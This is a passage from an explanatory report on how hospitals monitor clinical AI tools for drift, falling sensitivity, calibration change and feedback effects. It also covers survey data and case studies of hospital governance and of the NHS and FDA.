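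| Weeks | Shifts in patient mix, data or scores | A new disease, a new laboratory test, different referrals | Data that look the same but now mean something else | Institution, with the manufacturer |
| Months | Calibration; sensitivity against confirmed diagnoses | Predicted risks that are too high or low; a rise in missed cases | Small falls; failures in a small group | Institution, with the manufacturer |
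| Years | Subgroup performance; patient outcomes | A tool that fails one group, or that is accurate but doesn't help | Very rare harms; the cause of a change | Regulator or manufacturer, with data from many hospitals |

Fast checks on a model's inputs cannot replace slower checks on its performance. If a fault stops lactate results from reaching the record, an input check can detect it with the first affected patient. But a sepsis score that has become worse at recognising sepsis from complete, accurate data would pass every input check.

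The last column omits the clinical team because teams seldom see these figures. A team can still help by reviewing its missed diagnoses at regular meetings, which gives the hospital the confirmed cases needed for the slower signals.

Research on monitoring methods is thin. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) screened 13,329 records and found 39 sources that described a specific method. A third were opinion papers or narrative reviews, and another third were simulations. Only nine reported any test or use of the method in clinical care. Most sources proposed familiar measures such as sensitivity and AUROC, usually without saying why. Each method designed especially for clinical AI appeared in only one source, so no second group had checked it.

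The review's searches ended in November 2023. Researchers have published more since, but much of the evidence still comes from simulations and past data. Such studies can show how quickly a method would raise an alarm under stated assumptions, but not whether hospital staff would respond.

### Checking inputs and counting alerts

Software can check each value before the model uses it. If the lactate result is missing, the software can withhold the sepsis score instead of showing one that is too low. Unlike the slower signals, this check can protect the patient whose data are faulty. Staff can also count how often scores are withheld. Andersen and colleagues describe a group that tracked how often missing data prevented a model of patients' sleep from producing any output.

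Hospitals can track counts with a control chart, which the physicist Walter Shewhart devised for factories in the 1920s. Staff plot the count each week and draw limits, usually three standard deviations above and below its normal average. A point outside the limits is a reason to investigate.

Suppose the 1,000 patients in the earlier example are one week's admissions, so the tool normally raises 135 alarms a week. If alarms occur independently, the standard deviation is about √135, or 11.6, and the chart's limits are roughly 100 and 170. When the laboratory's new equipment raised the total to 230, the count would have exceeded the upper limit in the first week.

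The fall in sensitivity that lowered the count only to 125 would leave it well inside the limits. Averaging counts over three months could reveal the drop, but staff could not tell it from a slight fall in the number of patients with the disease. Holidays and flu seasons also make real counts vary more than this calculation assumes, so a hospital should set its limits from its own records.

### Shifts in patients and data

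A hospital can also compare this month's patients with earlier ones without knowing anybody's diagnosis. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested this on 239,235 chest X-rays from a three-site hospital system in Ontario. Their model rated each X-ray for 14 findings, such as pneumonia. To look for drift during the pandemic, they:

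1. drew 500 X-rays from a recent period of about 30 days and 500 from an earlier one;
2. reduced each X-ray to a list of numbers that summarised the image and the model's 14 ratings;
3. tested whether the two sets of numbers could plausibly come from the same population.

When COVID-19 arrived in March 2020, hazy patches in both lungs became common on X-rays, and patients with other illnesses stayed away. Radiologists could easily see the change. The test also detected it, after a delay, but the model's average AUROC barely changed.

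The stable AUROC measured how well the model recognised 14 familiar findings. The model had no category for COVID-19, so the stable AUROC does not show that it was safe for the new patients. The drift signal shows that the hospital's patients have changed and that someone should check the model again, but it does not show that anyone came to harm.

In further experiments, the researchers deliberately altered the patient mix and found that the test needed a lot of data to detect the change. With 500 images in each set, it never detected an added group of men, even when they made up half of the set. With 4,000 images, it detected them once they made up 40%. A large radiology service takes 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one may need months.

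Detection also depended on the age of the added patients. Adding 5% more patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger the test, but it took 30% more patients aged 65 or over. A hospital could therefore miss a change that mainly affected its older patients.

Kore and colleagues point out that drift detection can also show when an audit has gone out of date. Suppose 8% of a tool's alerts are wrong for men and 20% for women, and staff audit 90 men and 10 women each month to match their patients. They will find an error rate of about 9%. If the hospital then starts treating mostly women, the true rate could rise to 19%, but the audit would still show 9% if staff kept sampling 90 men and 10 women.

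Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, used a similar test on the records of 143,049 patients from general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals. Their model predicted death within two weeks. The test detected differences between teaching and community hospitals, and changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests. It did not detect two other hospitals' switch to a more sensitive troponin test for heart damage.

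Some of these shifts did affect the model. Its AUROC for patients with diseases of the nervous system fell by 0.26 after one of the changes in blood testing, so the hospital would have had good reason to act on that alarm.

The researchers then simulated running the model from March 2019 to August 2020 and retraining it whenever the test detected a shift. This worked better than retraining at fixed intervals or leaving it unchanged. But the reported gain in AUROC over the unchanged model was 0.44, which is hard to believe. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have had to score 0.56 or less, close to chance, yet it scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in the researchers' analysis by diagnosis.

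Retraining may still help, but nobody tried this method on live patients. Retraining can also make a model worse, as Subasri and colleagues found when they used longer stretches of data. Their study shares several researchers and some hospitals with the chest X-ray study, so neither independently confirms the other.

A detectable shift may not affect the model's task, and even one that does may not harm patients. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, which examines chest X-ray monitors that give conflicting results, notes that current guidance recommends that hospitals link monitoring to a declared response. Without one, staff may spend weeks debating whether an alarm matters.

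These signals are most useful when outcomes take time to appear. *Ensuring fair, safe, and interpretable artificial intelligence-based prediction tools* describes a model at an American academic medical centre that predicts which cancer patients will visit the emergency department within 30 days. Staff used "leading indicators", such as changes in the data, to monitor the model before the 30 days were up.

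### How many confirmed cases a hospital needs

To find out whether a tool is missing more patients, a hospital has to compare its output with confirmed diagnoses. Suppose an image reader normally catches 90% of bleeds, and the hospital wants to know if that has fallen to 80%. The standard normal approximation gives the number of confirmed bleeds it needs:

n = [z₁ × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂ × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

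Here p₀ is the usual sensitivity, 0.90, and p₁ is the lower one, 0.80. The value z₁ = 1.645 allows a 5% chance of a false alarm in a one-sided test, meaning one that looks only for a fall. The value z₂ = 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real, which statisticians call 80% power. So

n = [1.645 × 0.3 + 0.842 × 0.4]² / 0.1² = 0.830² / 0.01 ≈ 69.

Among 69 bleeds, the tool would miss about seven if nothing had changed and about 14 if its sensitivity had fallen to 80%. The figure of 69 is an approximation and a little optimistic; an exact calculation gives 78. Rarer cases take longer to collect, and the table assumes that one hospital confirms two a week.

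| Fall in sensitivity | Cases needed | One hospital | A subgroup with a tenth of the cases | 20 hospitals pooling data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 70% | 20 | 10 weeks | About 2 years | Half a week |
| 90% to 80% | 69 | 35 weeks | 6.6 years | Under 2 weeks |
| 90% to 85% | 253 | 2.4 years | 24 years | 6 weeks |

Andersen and colleagues ask how many patients a tool must misclassify before a hospital can detect that it has got worse. In this example, the tool misses about seven extra patients before the hospital has enough cases to detect the change. If a faulty software update affected 20 hospitals, there would be about 140 extra misses if each monitored alone, but only about seven in total if they pooled their data.

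Pooling works less well when the fault affects only one hospital. If one hospital's sensitivity falls to 80% and the other 19 stay at 90%, the combined figure falls only to 89.5%. Detecting that drop would take about 22,600 cases, or nearly 11 years. Hospitals that share data therefore still need to watch their own figures, and whoever holds the pooled data should compare the hospitals.

### Why the real wait is longer

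The calculation assumes that the hospital soon learns of every case, but some diagnoses arrive late. If a tool flags a possible lung tumour, the patient may have a biopsy within weeks, whereas doctors may not find a missed tumour for a year. The first confirmed cases are therefore mostly ones the tool caught, which makes its recent sensitivity look better than it is. One proposal in Andersen and colleagues' review is to check the model against an earlier outcome, such as deaths within five days for a model that predicts deaths within 30. That shortens the wait but could miss a problem with predicting later deaths.

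Doctors may never diagnose some of the patients the tool missed. Suppose they confirm the disease in everyone the tool correctly flags, but in only one in five of those it misses. For every 100 patients with the disease, the hospital's records would show:

| True sensitivity | Caught and confirmed | Missed but later confirmed | Sensitivity in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 2 | 98% |
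| 80% | 80 | 4 | 95% |

A fall of ten points now looks like a fall of three. To detect it, the hospital would need about 263 recorded cases, which would take three years at its usual rate of two true cases a week. The problem gets worse if staff come to trust the tool and order fewer tests for patients it classifies as low-risk.

The remedy is to check a random sample of the patients the tool did not flag. This takes a lot of work because most of them do not have the disease. In the earlier example, 10 of the 865 unflagged patients had it, so reviewers would have to examine about 87 patients to find each missed case.

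Staff will also look at the data more than once during those 35 weeks, and each look could raise a false alarm. If a safety officer tests each month's new cases separately, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. After a few false alarms, people may stop paying attention.

A simple correction divides the 5% by the number of planned looks. With 12 looks, z₁ rises from 1.645 to about 2.64, and the hospital needs 128 cases instead of 69. At two cases a week, that takes 64 weeks. The correction is stricter than necessary when each look includes all the earlier cases.

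The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, handles repeated looks more efficiently. For the image reader, staff would keep a running score, starting at zero, and update it after every confirmed bleed. A miss adds 0.69, the natural logarithm of 0.20/0.10. A catch subtracts 0.12, because the natural logarithm of 0.80/0.90 is −0.12. The score never goes below zero, so a long run of good results can't offset a later failure.

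If the hospital sets the threshold for investigation at a score of 3, five misses in a row are enough to reach it. After a fall to 80%, a standard approximation suggests the score would take an average of about 50 cases, or 25 weeks, to reach the threshold. False alarms would occur about once every four years or less often. A lower threshold would shorten the wait but produce more false alarms.

### Calibration can change while ranking holds

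Sensitivity depends on a threshold, but a hospital can also check the predicted risks themselves. According to El Arab and colleagues, Chi and colleagues (2022) found that the calibration of cancer survival models could get worse while their discrimination stayed fairly stable. Better treatment could cause this. If it cut every patient's risk of death by a fifth, a predicted risk of 20% would correspond to a true risk of 16%.

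*Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* gives an example from outside hospitals of overprediction that monitoring AUROC alone would have largely missed. A model trained on 2016 survey data predicted which American adults had severe tooth loss. By 2024, its AUROC had fallen only from 0.864 to 0.850, but the ratio of observed to predicted cases had fallen from 1.01 to 0.79, meaning that only 79 cases occurred for every 100 the model predicted.

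*Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* reports a similar pattern in intensive care data from the Silesia region of Poland. A model continued to rank patients well but predicted too many deaths in the most recent period. The paper calls this "level drift", which a hospital can correct by re-estimating the baseline risk. It uses "structural drift" for cases where the links between patients' features and their outcomes have changed so much that the model needs refitting.

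A hospital that detects level drift can therefore fix it without a new model, but it still has to collect the outcomes. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes models for COVID-19 patients in New York. Researchers monitored the models over a moving window of 2,000 patients and updated them whenever miscalibration crossed a set limit. The updated models stayed well calibrated through later waves of the pandemic. A hospital with 50 suitable patients a week would need 40 weeks to fill such a window.

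### Small groups and patient outcomes

A tool can work well on average but fail one group of patients. In the sample-size example, a single hospital would need more than six years to detect a ten-point fall in a group that makes up a tenth of the cases. By then the manufacturer would probably have replaced the software. Only three of Andersen and colleagues' 39 sources discussed monitoring fairness between groups, and one of those three had put a method into use.

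To monitor small patient groups, a hospital has little choice but to share data. The regulator or manufacturer would need counts of caught and missed cases from every site, broken down by group. Systems for reporting single incidents do not supply these counts.

Effects on patients' health are also hard to detect. To find a rise in deaths from 10% to 11%, with the same 5% test and 80% power, a hospital would need about 11,600 patients before introducing the tool and as many after. With 50 patients a week, each period would last four and a half years. New treatments and staff changes over those nine years could easily explain a difference of one point. Randomised trials are a better way to find out if a tool helps, because both groups receive care over the same period.

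### When a successful tool looks like a failing one

An alert that leads to successful early treatment can look in the records like a false alarm, as could happen with the Epic sepsis model. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* calls such a model a "victim of its own success".

The example of 1,000 patients shows how large this effect can be. The tool flags 40 of the 50 patients who would deteriorate without treatment, and 95 who would not. Suppose treatment then prevents half of the 40 from deteriorating.

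| | Before treatment has any effect | After treatment prevents 20 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and deteriorated | 40 | 20 |
| Flagged and did not deteriorate | 95 | 115 |
| Not flagged and deteriorated | 10 | 10 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| Apparent positive predictive value | 30% | 15% |

The tool is equally accurate in both columns, and 20 patients are better off. But someone who looked only at the figures might switch it off, because the tool would appear worse as the treatment became more effective.

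Retraining on these records could be worse still. Patients with these warning signs would seldom deteriorate in the records, so the new version would give them lower risks, and doctors might stop giving them early treatment. El Arab and colleagues report that Kim and colleagues (2025) showed how a successful model can appear to fail in this way. Kim's team also found that monitoring that accounts for the feedback can avoid harmful retraining.

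Control charts and CUSUMs do not solve this problem by themselves. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024) note that proposals to use them largely assume that the algorithm has no effect on its surroundings. This assumption holds in a silent trial but not for a live sepsis alert.

One solution is to hide the output from clinicians for a random group of patients, which raises the same ethical problem as the silent group at Penda Health. Another is to record who received treatment and compare patients whom doctors treated alike. That comparison is reliable only if the records contain the reasons for treatment, but doctors often act on things they do not write down.

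The opposite error is more dangerous because the model's accuracy figures look good. Suppose a model predicts that a patient will not survive intensive care, so doctors do not offer it, and the patient dies. The record counts the prediction as correct even if intensive care would have saved the patient. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* finds that a model can keep its accuracy after deployment and still cause harm, and that worse discrimination after deployment can be a sign of benefit. A hospital therefore needs more than accuracy figures to judge a tool that guides treatment.

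### What override rates can and cannot show

Overrides are easy to count, because software can log them immediately and nobody has to wait for a diagnosis. But a low override rate can mean that the tool is good or that its users are inattentive. Imagine two wards that each receive 1,000 outputs from different tools and override 20 of them:

| | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 20 | 100 |
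| Wrong outputs overridden | 19 | 19 |
| Correct outputs overridden | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 1 | 81 |

Ward A and Ward B both have an override rate of 2%, but staff catch 95% of the errors on Ward A and 19% on Ward B. A high override rate is just as hard to interpret, because the tool may be poor or staff may dismiss it by habit. If the rate falls over six months, the tool may have improved, or staff may have grown tired of checking it.

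An audit of accepted outputs would distinguish these two wards. In a random sample of 100 from each, auditors who could recognise the errors would find about eight on Ward B and probably none on Ward A. But auditors can learn little about staff attentiveness if the tool is rarely wrong. Staff who see one error in 1,000 outputs have almost no chance to show whether they would notice errors if they became more common, and the hospital needs to know that before the tool breaks down.

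Seeded test cases can show whether clinicians catch findings that the AI misses. Airports use a similar method: software adds pictures of weapons to X-rays of real luggage, then shows the screener a message that it was a test. A radiology department could insert an old scan with a known bleed, without the AI's usual mark, and check whether the radiologist reports the bleed.

By the same sample-size formula, distinguishing an 80% catch rate from a 90% one takes about 69 scans seeded with errors, which a department could insert over a month or two instead of waiting for real errors. That is enough to judge a department but not one radiologist, because a radiologist who caught eight of ten seeded errors could have a true catch rate between about 44% and 97%.

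Seeded scans take radiologists' time away from patients, so a department can't use many of them. Staff may also recognise a fake, for example because the patient has no earlier images, or may be more careful while they know tests are under way. Results also depend on the errors chosen. If the missed bleeds are large, a good score is little evidence that staff would catch small ones near the skull base.

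Staff should know in advance that the hospital uses test cases, even if they don't know which cases are tests. They also need to trust that managers won't use the results to punish individuals, or they may focus on spotting the tests. The software must reveal each test as soon as the radiologist responds, so that nobody phones a ward about a test case.

The method is harder to use with other kinds of AI. If a doctor missed a false sentence seeded into an AI scribe's note, it could stay in a real patient's record unless the software removed it before anyone relied on the note. The best check on the sepsis score is for the nurse to examine the patient, which she cannot do if the patient is fictional. Hiding a real alert to see whether she notices the illness anyway would put the patient at risk, so hospitals would have to test that in a simulation.

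## Surveys and case studies of how hospitals oversee AI

A hospital can use control charts and similar methods only if someone lists its AI tools, chooses measures for each one and reads the results. A few large health systems have described how they organise this work. For most other American hospitals, the main evidence is a yearly survey in which one person answers for the whole hospital.

### From inventory to retirement

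Duke University's health system set up a formal procedure for overseeing predictive models in 2021. *A framework for the oversight and local deployment of safe and high-quality prediction models* (Bedoya and colleagues, 2022) describes a committee that takes models through four phases: development, silent evaluation, a period of use to see whether the model helps, and general deployment. The committee reviews the evidence before a model enters the next phase. It was managing 52 models when the article appeared.

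Mount Sinai in New York has more than 100 live uses of AI and built about a third of them itself, according to TechTarget's *As AI tools multiply, health systems are centralizing AI management*. An independent assurance lab tests higher-risk tools before deployment and monitors them afterwards. A separate governance team acts on the lab's recommendations.

Inova Health in Virginia used to track its AI tools in spreadsheets. Vendors' performance reports each covered a single feature, so Inova could not easily compare tools. The leader who sponsored a tool also completed its ethics assessment, so the assessment was not independent.

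| Step | What the hospital does | Published example |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Lists every tool and where staff use it | Inova's spreadsheets, now moving to a shared platform |
| Risk rating | Decides how much scrutiny each tool needs | Mount Sinai sends higher-risk tools to its lab |
| Local test | Runs the tool on the hospital's own patients | Duke's silent evaluation |
| Approval | Accepts, limits or rejects the tool | Mount Sinai's governance team |
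| Named owner | Makes one person answerable for the tool | Inova's sponsoring leaders, at least before approval |
| Monitoring | Tracks performance and safety in use | Mount Sinai's lab |
| Stopping rule | Sets in advance which result suspends the tool, and who suspends it | Not described at Inova or Mount Sinai |
| Retirement | Withdraws the tool and tells its users | Not described at Inova or Mount Sinai |

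The risk rating determines which tools get a thorough test, so a mistake in the rating affects every later step. *The AI and data rules CIOs won't leave behind in 2026*, from Becker's Hospital Review, describes one health system that plans a quick review for products from vendors it knows and trusts, and a comprehensive review for higher-risk tools. That saves time, but familiarity with a vendor is weak evidence about a particular product, as it was for the hundreds of hospitals that knew Epic when they adopted its first sepsis model.

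A stopping rule for the image reader could let the safety officer suspend the software on the day its running score crosses the threshold, instead of waiting for the next committee meeting. Hospitals can also easily neglect to retire old software, as their continued use of version 1 of the Epic model showed.

### Seventy tools and a dozen more each month

Inova has about 70 AI features in use and adds 12 or more a month. At that rate it will have more than 200 within a year.

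A hypothetical committee meets for two hours a month, considers every new feature and reviews each existing one once a year. With 70 existing features, it would have about 18 items per meeting and less than seven minutes for each. A year later, with more features to review, it would have about 30 items and four minutes for each. A committee with so little time can do little more than approve what its staff have prepared, so the quality of oversight depends mostly on those staff.

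Inova responded by helping a company called Signal 1 develop a platform that holds the inventory, the approval process and the monitoring. At first, Inova's teams chose data connections and measures separately for each tool. They now start from standard sets, which Jon McManus, Inova's chief data and AI officer, says cover about 95% of what a tool's monitoring typically needs. The 95% refers to the measures a team would choose, not the share of errors the monitoring catches.

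Adding tools to the monitoring took roughly six to eight weeks. If each new tool takes that long, Inova will have about 17 to 22 tools waiting to be monitored at any time, and some of them may already be in use.

Mount Sinai is trying the same platform on four very different technologies, including a tool for patient messages and a medical imaging application. It will compare the results with those of its existing process before deciding how widely to use the platform. That comparison should be more informative than Inova's experience so far, because Inova helped build the product and TechTarget does not mention any error the platform caught at either organization.

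The article also gives no staff numbers or costs, and published figures are scarce. Advisory Board (2025) reports a survey of 182 hospital leaders by the market research firm Black Book, in which the median hospital planned to spend 4.2% of its 2026 budget for IT quality or safety on AI governance. The median was 6.8% for large health systems and 2.3% for small hospitals, which presumably also have smaller budgets. These figures are only rough, given the survey's size and commercial source.

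### Do 58% or 79% of hospitals monitor their models?

The American Hospital Association's yearly IT survey is the best national source. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that 65% of hospitals used predictive models in 2023. Of those hospitals, 61% had tested the models' accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested for bias, meaning differences in performance between groups of patients.

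The figures for 2024 look much better. The federal data brief *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Of those hospitals, 82% evaluated their models for accuracy, 74% evaluated them for bias, and 79% evaluated or monitored them after implementation.

Most of the apparent improvement comes from a change in what the percentages count. The survey asked what share of a hospital's models "have been evaluated using data from your hospital or health system", with the options all, most, some, few, none and don't know. A hospital that had checked one model out of twenty could answer "few" and still count towards the 82%.

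| Share of hospitals using predictive AI | 2023, all or most models | 2023, any models | 2024, all or most models | 2024, any models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluated accuracy | 63% | 80% | 71% | 82% |
| Evaluated bias | 44% | 73% | 57% | 74% |
| Evaluated or monitored after implementation | Not asked | Not asked | 58% | 79% |

The 61% and 44% that Fierce Healthcare reports for 2023 closely match the figures for "all or most models". By that measure, accuracy testing rose by about eight percentage points in a year and bias testing by 13. The share of hospitals doing any testing hardly changed, so the improvement came mainly from hospitals that already tested some models and began testing more.

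The same distinction explains a lower figure for monitoring. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) used the same survey and found that 58.1% of hospitals monitored their models after implementation, which matches the federal brief's 58% for all or most models. About half of the other 42% monitored some or a few of their models, so Conteh and colleagues' later statement that "only 58.1%" of hospitals performed such monitoring understates how many hospitals did any.

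Most of the remaining hospitals apparently did not know whether anyone monitored their models. In the federal brief, 18% of respondents answered "don't know". If the brief counts them in the total, as it seems to, only about 3% said that nobody monitored any of their models. A "don't know" from an IT chief is worrying in a different way from a "no". A department that does not report to the IT chief may be monitoring the models, or everyone may assume that someone else is doing it.

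In *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) found that 46.7% of hospitals using predictive models performed all three checks on most or all of their models, while 32.6% performed none of them that widely.

### What a yes can mean

A hospital that answered "all models" may still have done very little evaluation. The survey did not ask when the hospital tested a model, how many patients it included or what it did about a poor result. A hospital that checked its sepsis score once, in the first month, could truthfully say it had evaluated the model. So could a hospital that counts alerts but never looks for patients the model missed. Because hospitals could use data from "your hospital or health system", a test at a large city hospital could count for a small rural one in the same group.

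The survey goes to each hospital's chief executive, who passes it to the person who knows most about health IT, usually the chief information officer. That person may know little about software that the radiology department bought for itself. They also have some reason to present the hospital's oversight favourably, and nobody checks the answers against records.

About half of hospitals responded in 2024. Smaller, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to reply, so the researchers weighted the results to compensate. But weighting can't correct for unmeasured differences, so if hospitals with good oversight were more willing to answer questions about it, the national figures are too high.

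The survey also can't show whether patients are safer where hospitals monitor more. Conteh and colleagues cite an observational study by Hwang and colleagues (2026) that compared hospitals' AI use with 70 quality measures. Hospitals using AI had better trends in pneumonia deaths but worse trends in readmissions and adherence to sepsis treatment standards. The study examined AI use rather than oversight, and hospitals that adopt AI differ from others in many ways.

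### Generative AI arrived faster than the data on its oversight

In the 2025 survey, the newest with published results, 81% of hospitals used some form of AI, 77% used generative AI and 69% used predictive AI (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). The 69% is not evidence that predictive AI use declined from the earlier 71%, because the questions and the group of hospitals in the calculation had changed.

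The share of hospitals using generative AI within the health record rose from 31.5% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. The most common use was the AI scribe, at 73% of hospitals. Hospitals with any AI reported an average of about nine of the 16 uses listed, and one use can involve several products.

Richwine and colleagues do not report on testing, monitoring or accountability. The 2024 questions on evaluation covered machine learning and "other predictive models", so they fit AI scribes and chat assistants poorly. The best national data on oversight therefore concern predictive models and date from before most hospitals had generative AI. The American Hospital Association (2026) has kept questions on AI adoption and use in its 2026 survey.

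In the 2024 data, the hospitals that tested their predictive models most thoroughly were apparently not the quickest to adopt generative AI. Everson and colleagues found that, among hospitals that did all three checks on their models, 40% already used generative AI and another 40% planned to within a year. Among hospitals that did only one check, 61% already used it. However, only 28% of hospitals that did no consistent checks used it, so thorough testing does not simply slow adoption.

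### Several groups accountable for the same model

In 2024, survey respondents also reported who was accountable for evaluating models, choosing any number of five groups. Chang and colleagues report that 66% named a committee for predictive AI, 60% named department leaders, 56% a committee for decision support in general, 55% a senior executive and 41% IT staff. About three-quarters named more than one group, 13% named all five and 3% said none.

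These answers could describe a sensible division of labour, in which each group has a task that suits its information. For the sepsis score, the IT staff could check that laboratory results reach it, the head of the emergency department could review missed cases, and the committee could decide whether to keep using it. Chang and colleagues compare the arrangement to the "three lines of defence" in banking, where front-line staff manage a risk, a separate team checks how they do it, and internal auditors check both.

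A hospital could give the same answers even if nobody there had tested the score since it went live. The IT staff might assume that the committee checks accuracy, while the committee expects the department to report problems and the department trusts that the committee would not have approved a bad tool. All three groups would still be accountable on paper. In banking, each line of defence has a different job, but the survey had no questions about what each group does or who has the authority to switch a model off.

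Hospitals may also tick several boxes for harmless reasons. A hospital may assign its radiology software to one group and its sepsis score to another, so that each tool has a single owner. Or the senior executive may chair the committee, so that two ticks refer to the same person.

It is unclear whether hospitals with a larger number of accountable groups evaluate more of their models. The federal brief reports the number of groups and the rates of evaluation separately, and the other analyses of the survey described here don't connect them. A simple comparison could mislead, because large health systems probably have both more committees and more analysts. A better test would be to pick one model, ask each named group separately who last evaluated it and when, and see whether their answers agree.

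In Black Book's survey, 33% of hospitals reported unclear ownership between IT, quality and compliance teams, and only 29% had AI policies that they both implemented and enforced, according to HIT Consultant (2025). *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* cites interviews at academic medical centres that found three types of governance: well-defined, emerging and "interpersonal". The last presumably relies on particular people knowing whom to ask, so it can disappear when one of them leaves. If some academic centres work this way, smaller hospitals probably do too.

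### Hospitals with fewer resources

The federal brief breaks the 2024 results down by type of hospital. The last three columns appear to include only hospitals that checked all or most of their models, because no weighted average of 76% and 41% could be 82%.

| Type of hospital | Used predictive AI | Evaluated accuracy | Evaluated bias | Monitored after implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a health system | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
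| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| 400 beds or more | 96% | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 59% | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| Leading record vendor | 90% | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Any other record vendor | 50% | 52% | 45% | 49% |

Belonging to a health system matters more to a hospital's oversight of AI than size does. A small hospital in a system can share analysts and committees with larger ones, while an independent hospital has to find its own.

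Independent hospitals are the least likely to monitor the AI they use, but fewer of them use it. Of every 100 independent hospitals, about 37 use predictive AI and 14 of those monitor all or most of their models, leaving 23 that use it without monitoring most of their models. Of every 100 hospitals in health systems, 86 use it and 53 monitor at that level, leaving 33. Help aimed only at small independent hospitals would therefore miss most of the hospitals with incomplete monitoring.

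Customers of Epic, the leading record vendor, reported more testing than other hospitals. Yet Fierce Healthcare reports that hospitals that build their own models test locally more often than those that use models from their record vendor. Both findings can be true, because Epic's customers may include more large health systems with their own analysts, and the brief's comparison does not adjust for such differences. The researchers who reported the 2023 figures also point out that building a model takes much the same skills as testing one.

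For-profit hospitals had the highest rates, at 83% for accuracy, 83% for bias and 81% for monitoring. These rates may be so similar because a few large chains gave the same answers for many hospitals. If so, the figures reflect what head offices require rather than what happens in each hospital.

Some methods are also too demanding for a small hospital. Conteh and colleagues describe DEPLOYR, a system for running and monitoring a hospital's own models inside the electronic health record. It requires cloud software, specialised programming, approved access to a data warehouse and registration with Epic. A hospital with one part-time analyst cannot run it. Such a hospital could still count its scans and alerts each day, but would depend on a larger partner or the vendor for anything more complex.

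### Chest imaging in the NHS

England has tried a more collective approach. In 2023 the NHS began a £21 million programme to bring AI for chest X-rays and CT scans to 66 hospital trusts, which worked together in 12 regional imaging networks. Ramsay and colleagues (2025) studied the programme's early stages in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*.

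Contracting took four to ten months longer than planned. By June 2025, 18 months after the contracts should have been complete, 23 of the 66 trusts were still not using the tools with patients. The obstacles included old and varied IT systems and the already heavy workloads of clinical staff.

The people choosing the software received so much technical information that they were likely to miss important details. Ramsay and colleagues suggest a national shortlist of approved suppliers to make local choices easier. A few specialists could then read the evidence thoroughly, instead of 12 networks each doing so in a hurry. But a mistake in the shortlist could affect every network, and each hospital would still need to test the software locally.

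The delays show how much work a hospital faces before monitoring can begin. Some of that time may have gone into necessary checks, so the delays alone don't establish that oversight failed. The study covers buying and installing the tools, so it can't show how well the hospitals later detected errors.

### Whom clinicians hold responsible

Some senior staff in the NHS programme worried about who would be accountable if the AI missed an abnormality. The researchers thought staff training had not dealt with such concerns well enough. English hospitals must appoint a clinical safety officer for this kind of software, but radiologists cannot tell from the appointment who will be held accountable for a missed tumour.

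Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other professionals at eight institutions for *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*. The participants saw AI as a support for their own judgement. They said their trust in it would depend on local validation, endorsement by their institution and clear accountability. Some described tools they expected to use rather than tools they had used, and the sample is too small to show how common these views are.

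Conteh and colleagues cite interviews by Adus and colleagues (2023) in which patients saw the doctor as the broker between them and the AI, but knew little about who in the hospital was accountable for it. Conteh and colleagues also found that research seldom separates four questions: who is legally liable, who must check the output, who in the hospital must monitor the tool, and what the vendor owes. Doctors who say they are responsible may mean only that they must check the output.

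The Jordanian participants can reasonably rely on an institution's endorsement if the institution has tested the tool. But in the American survey, about three in ten hospitals using predictive AI did not report evaluating the accuracy of all or most of their models. Clinicians at those hospitals might be relying on approval of a tool that was never tested locally.

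## What regulators' records reveal about devices in use

A hospital that has not tested a tool on its own patients may be relying on a regulator to share what other hospitals have learned. Regulators are well placed to do this because they can receive reports about one product from hundreds of sites. But most of the reports they receive describe single incidents, and few of those incidents involve the kinds of AI that doctors and nurses check every day.

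The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) gives the same total and reports that none of the devices authorised by then used generative AI. The true number of authorised devices is probably a little higher, because the FDA adds a device only after publishing a summary of its decision (FDA, *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List*).

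Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered prospective trial. Three had been tested for effects on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Regulators therefore have to learn most of what they know about harm from records of use.

### What a regulator receives

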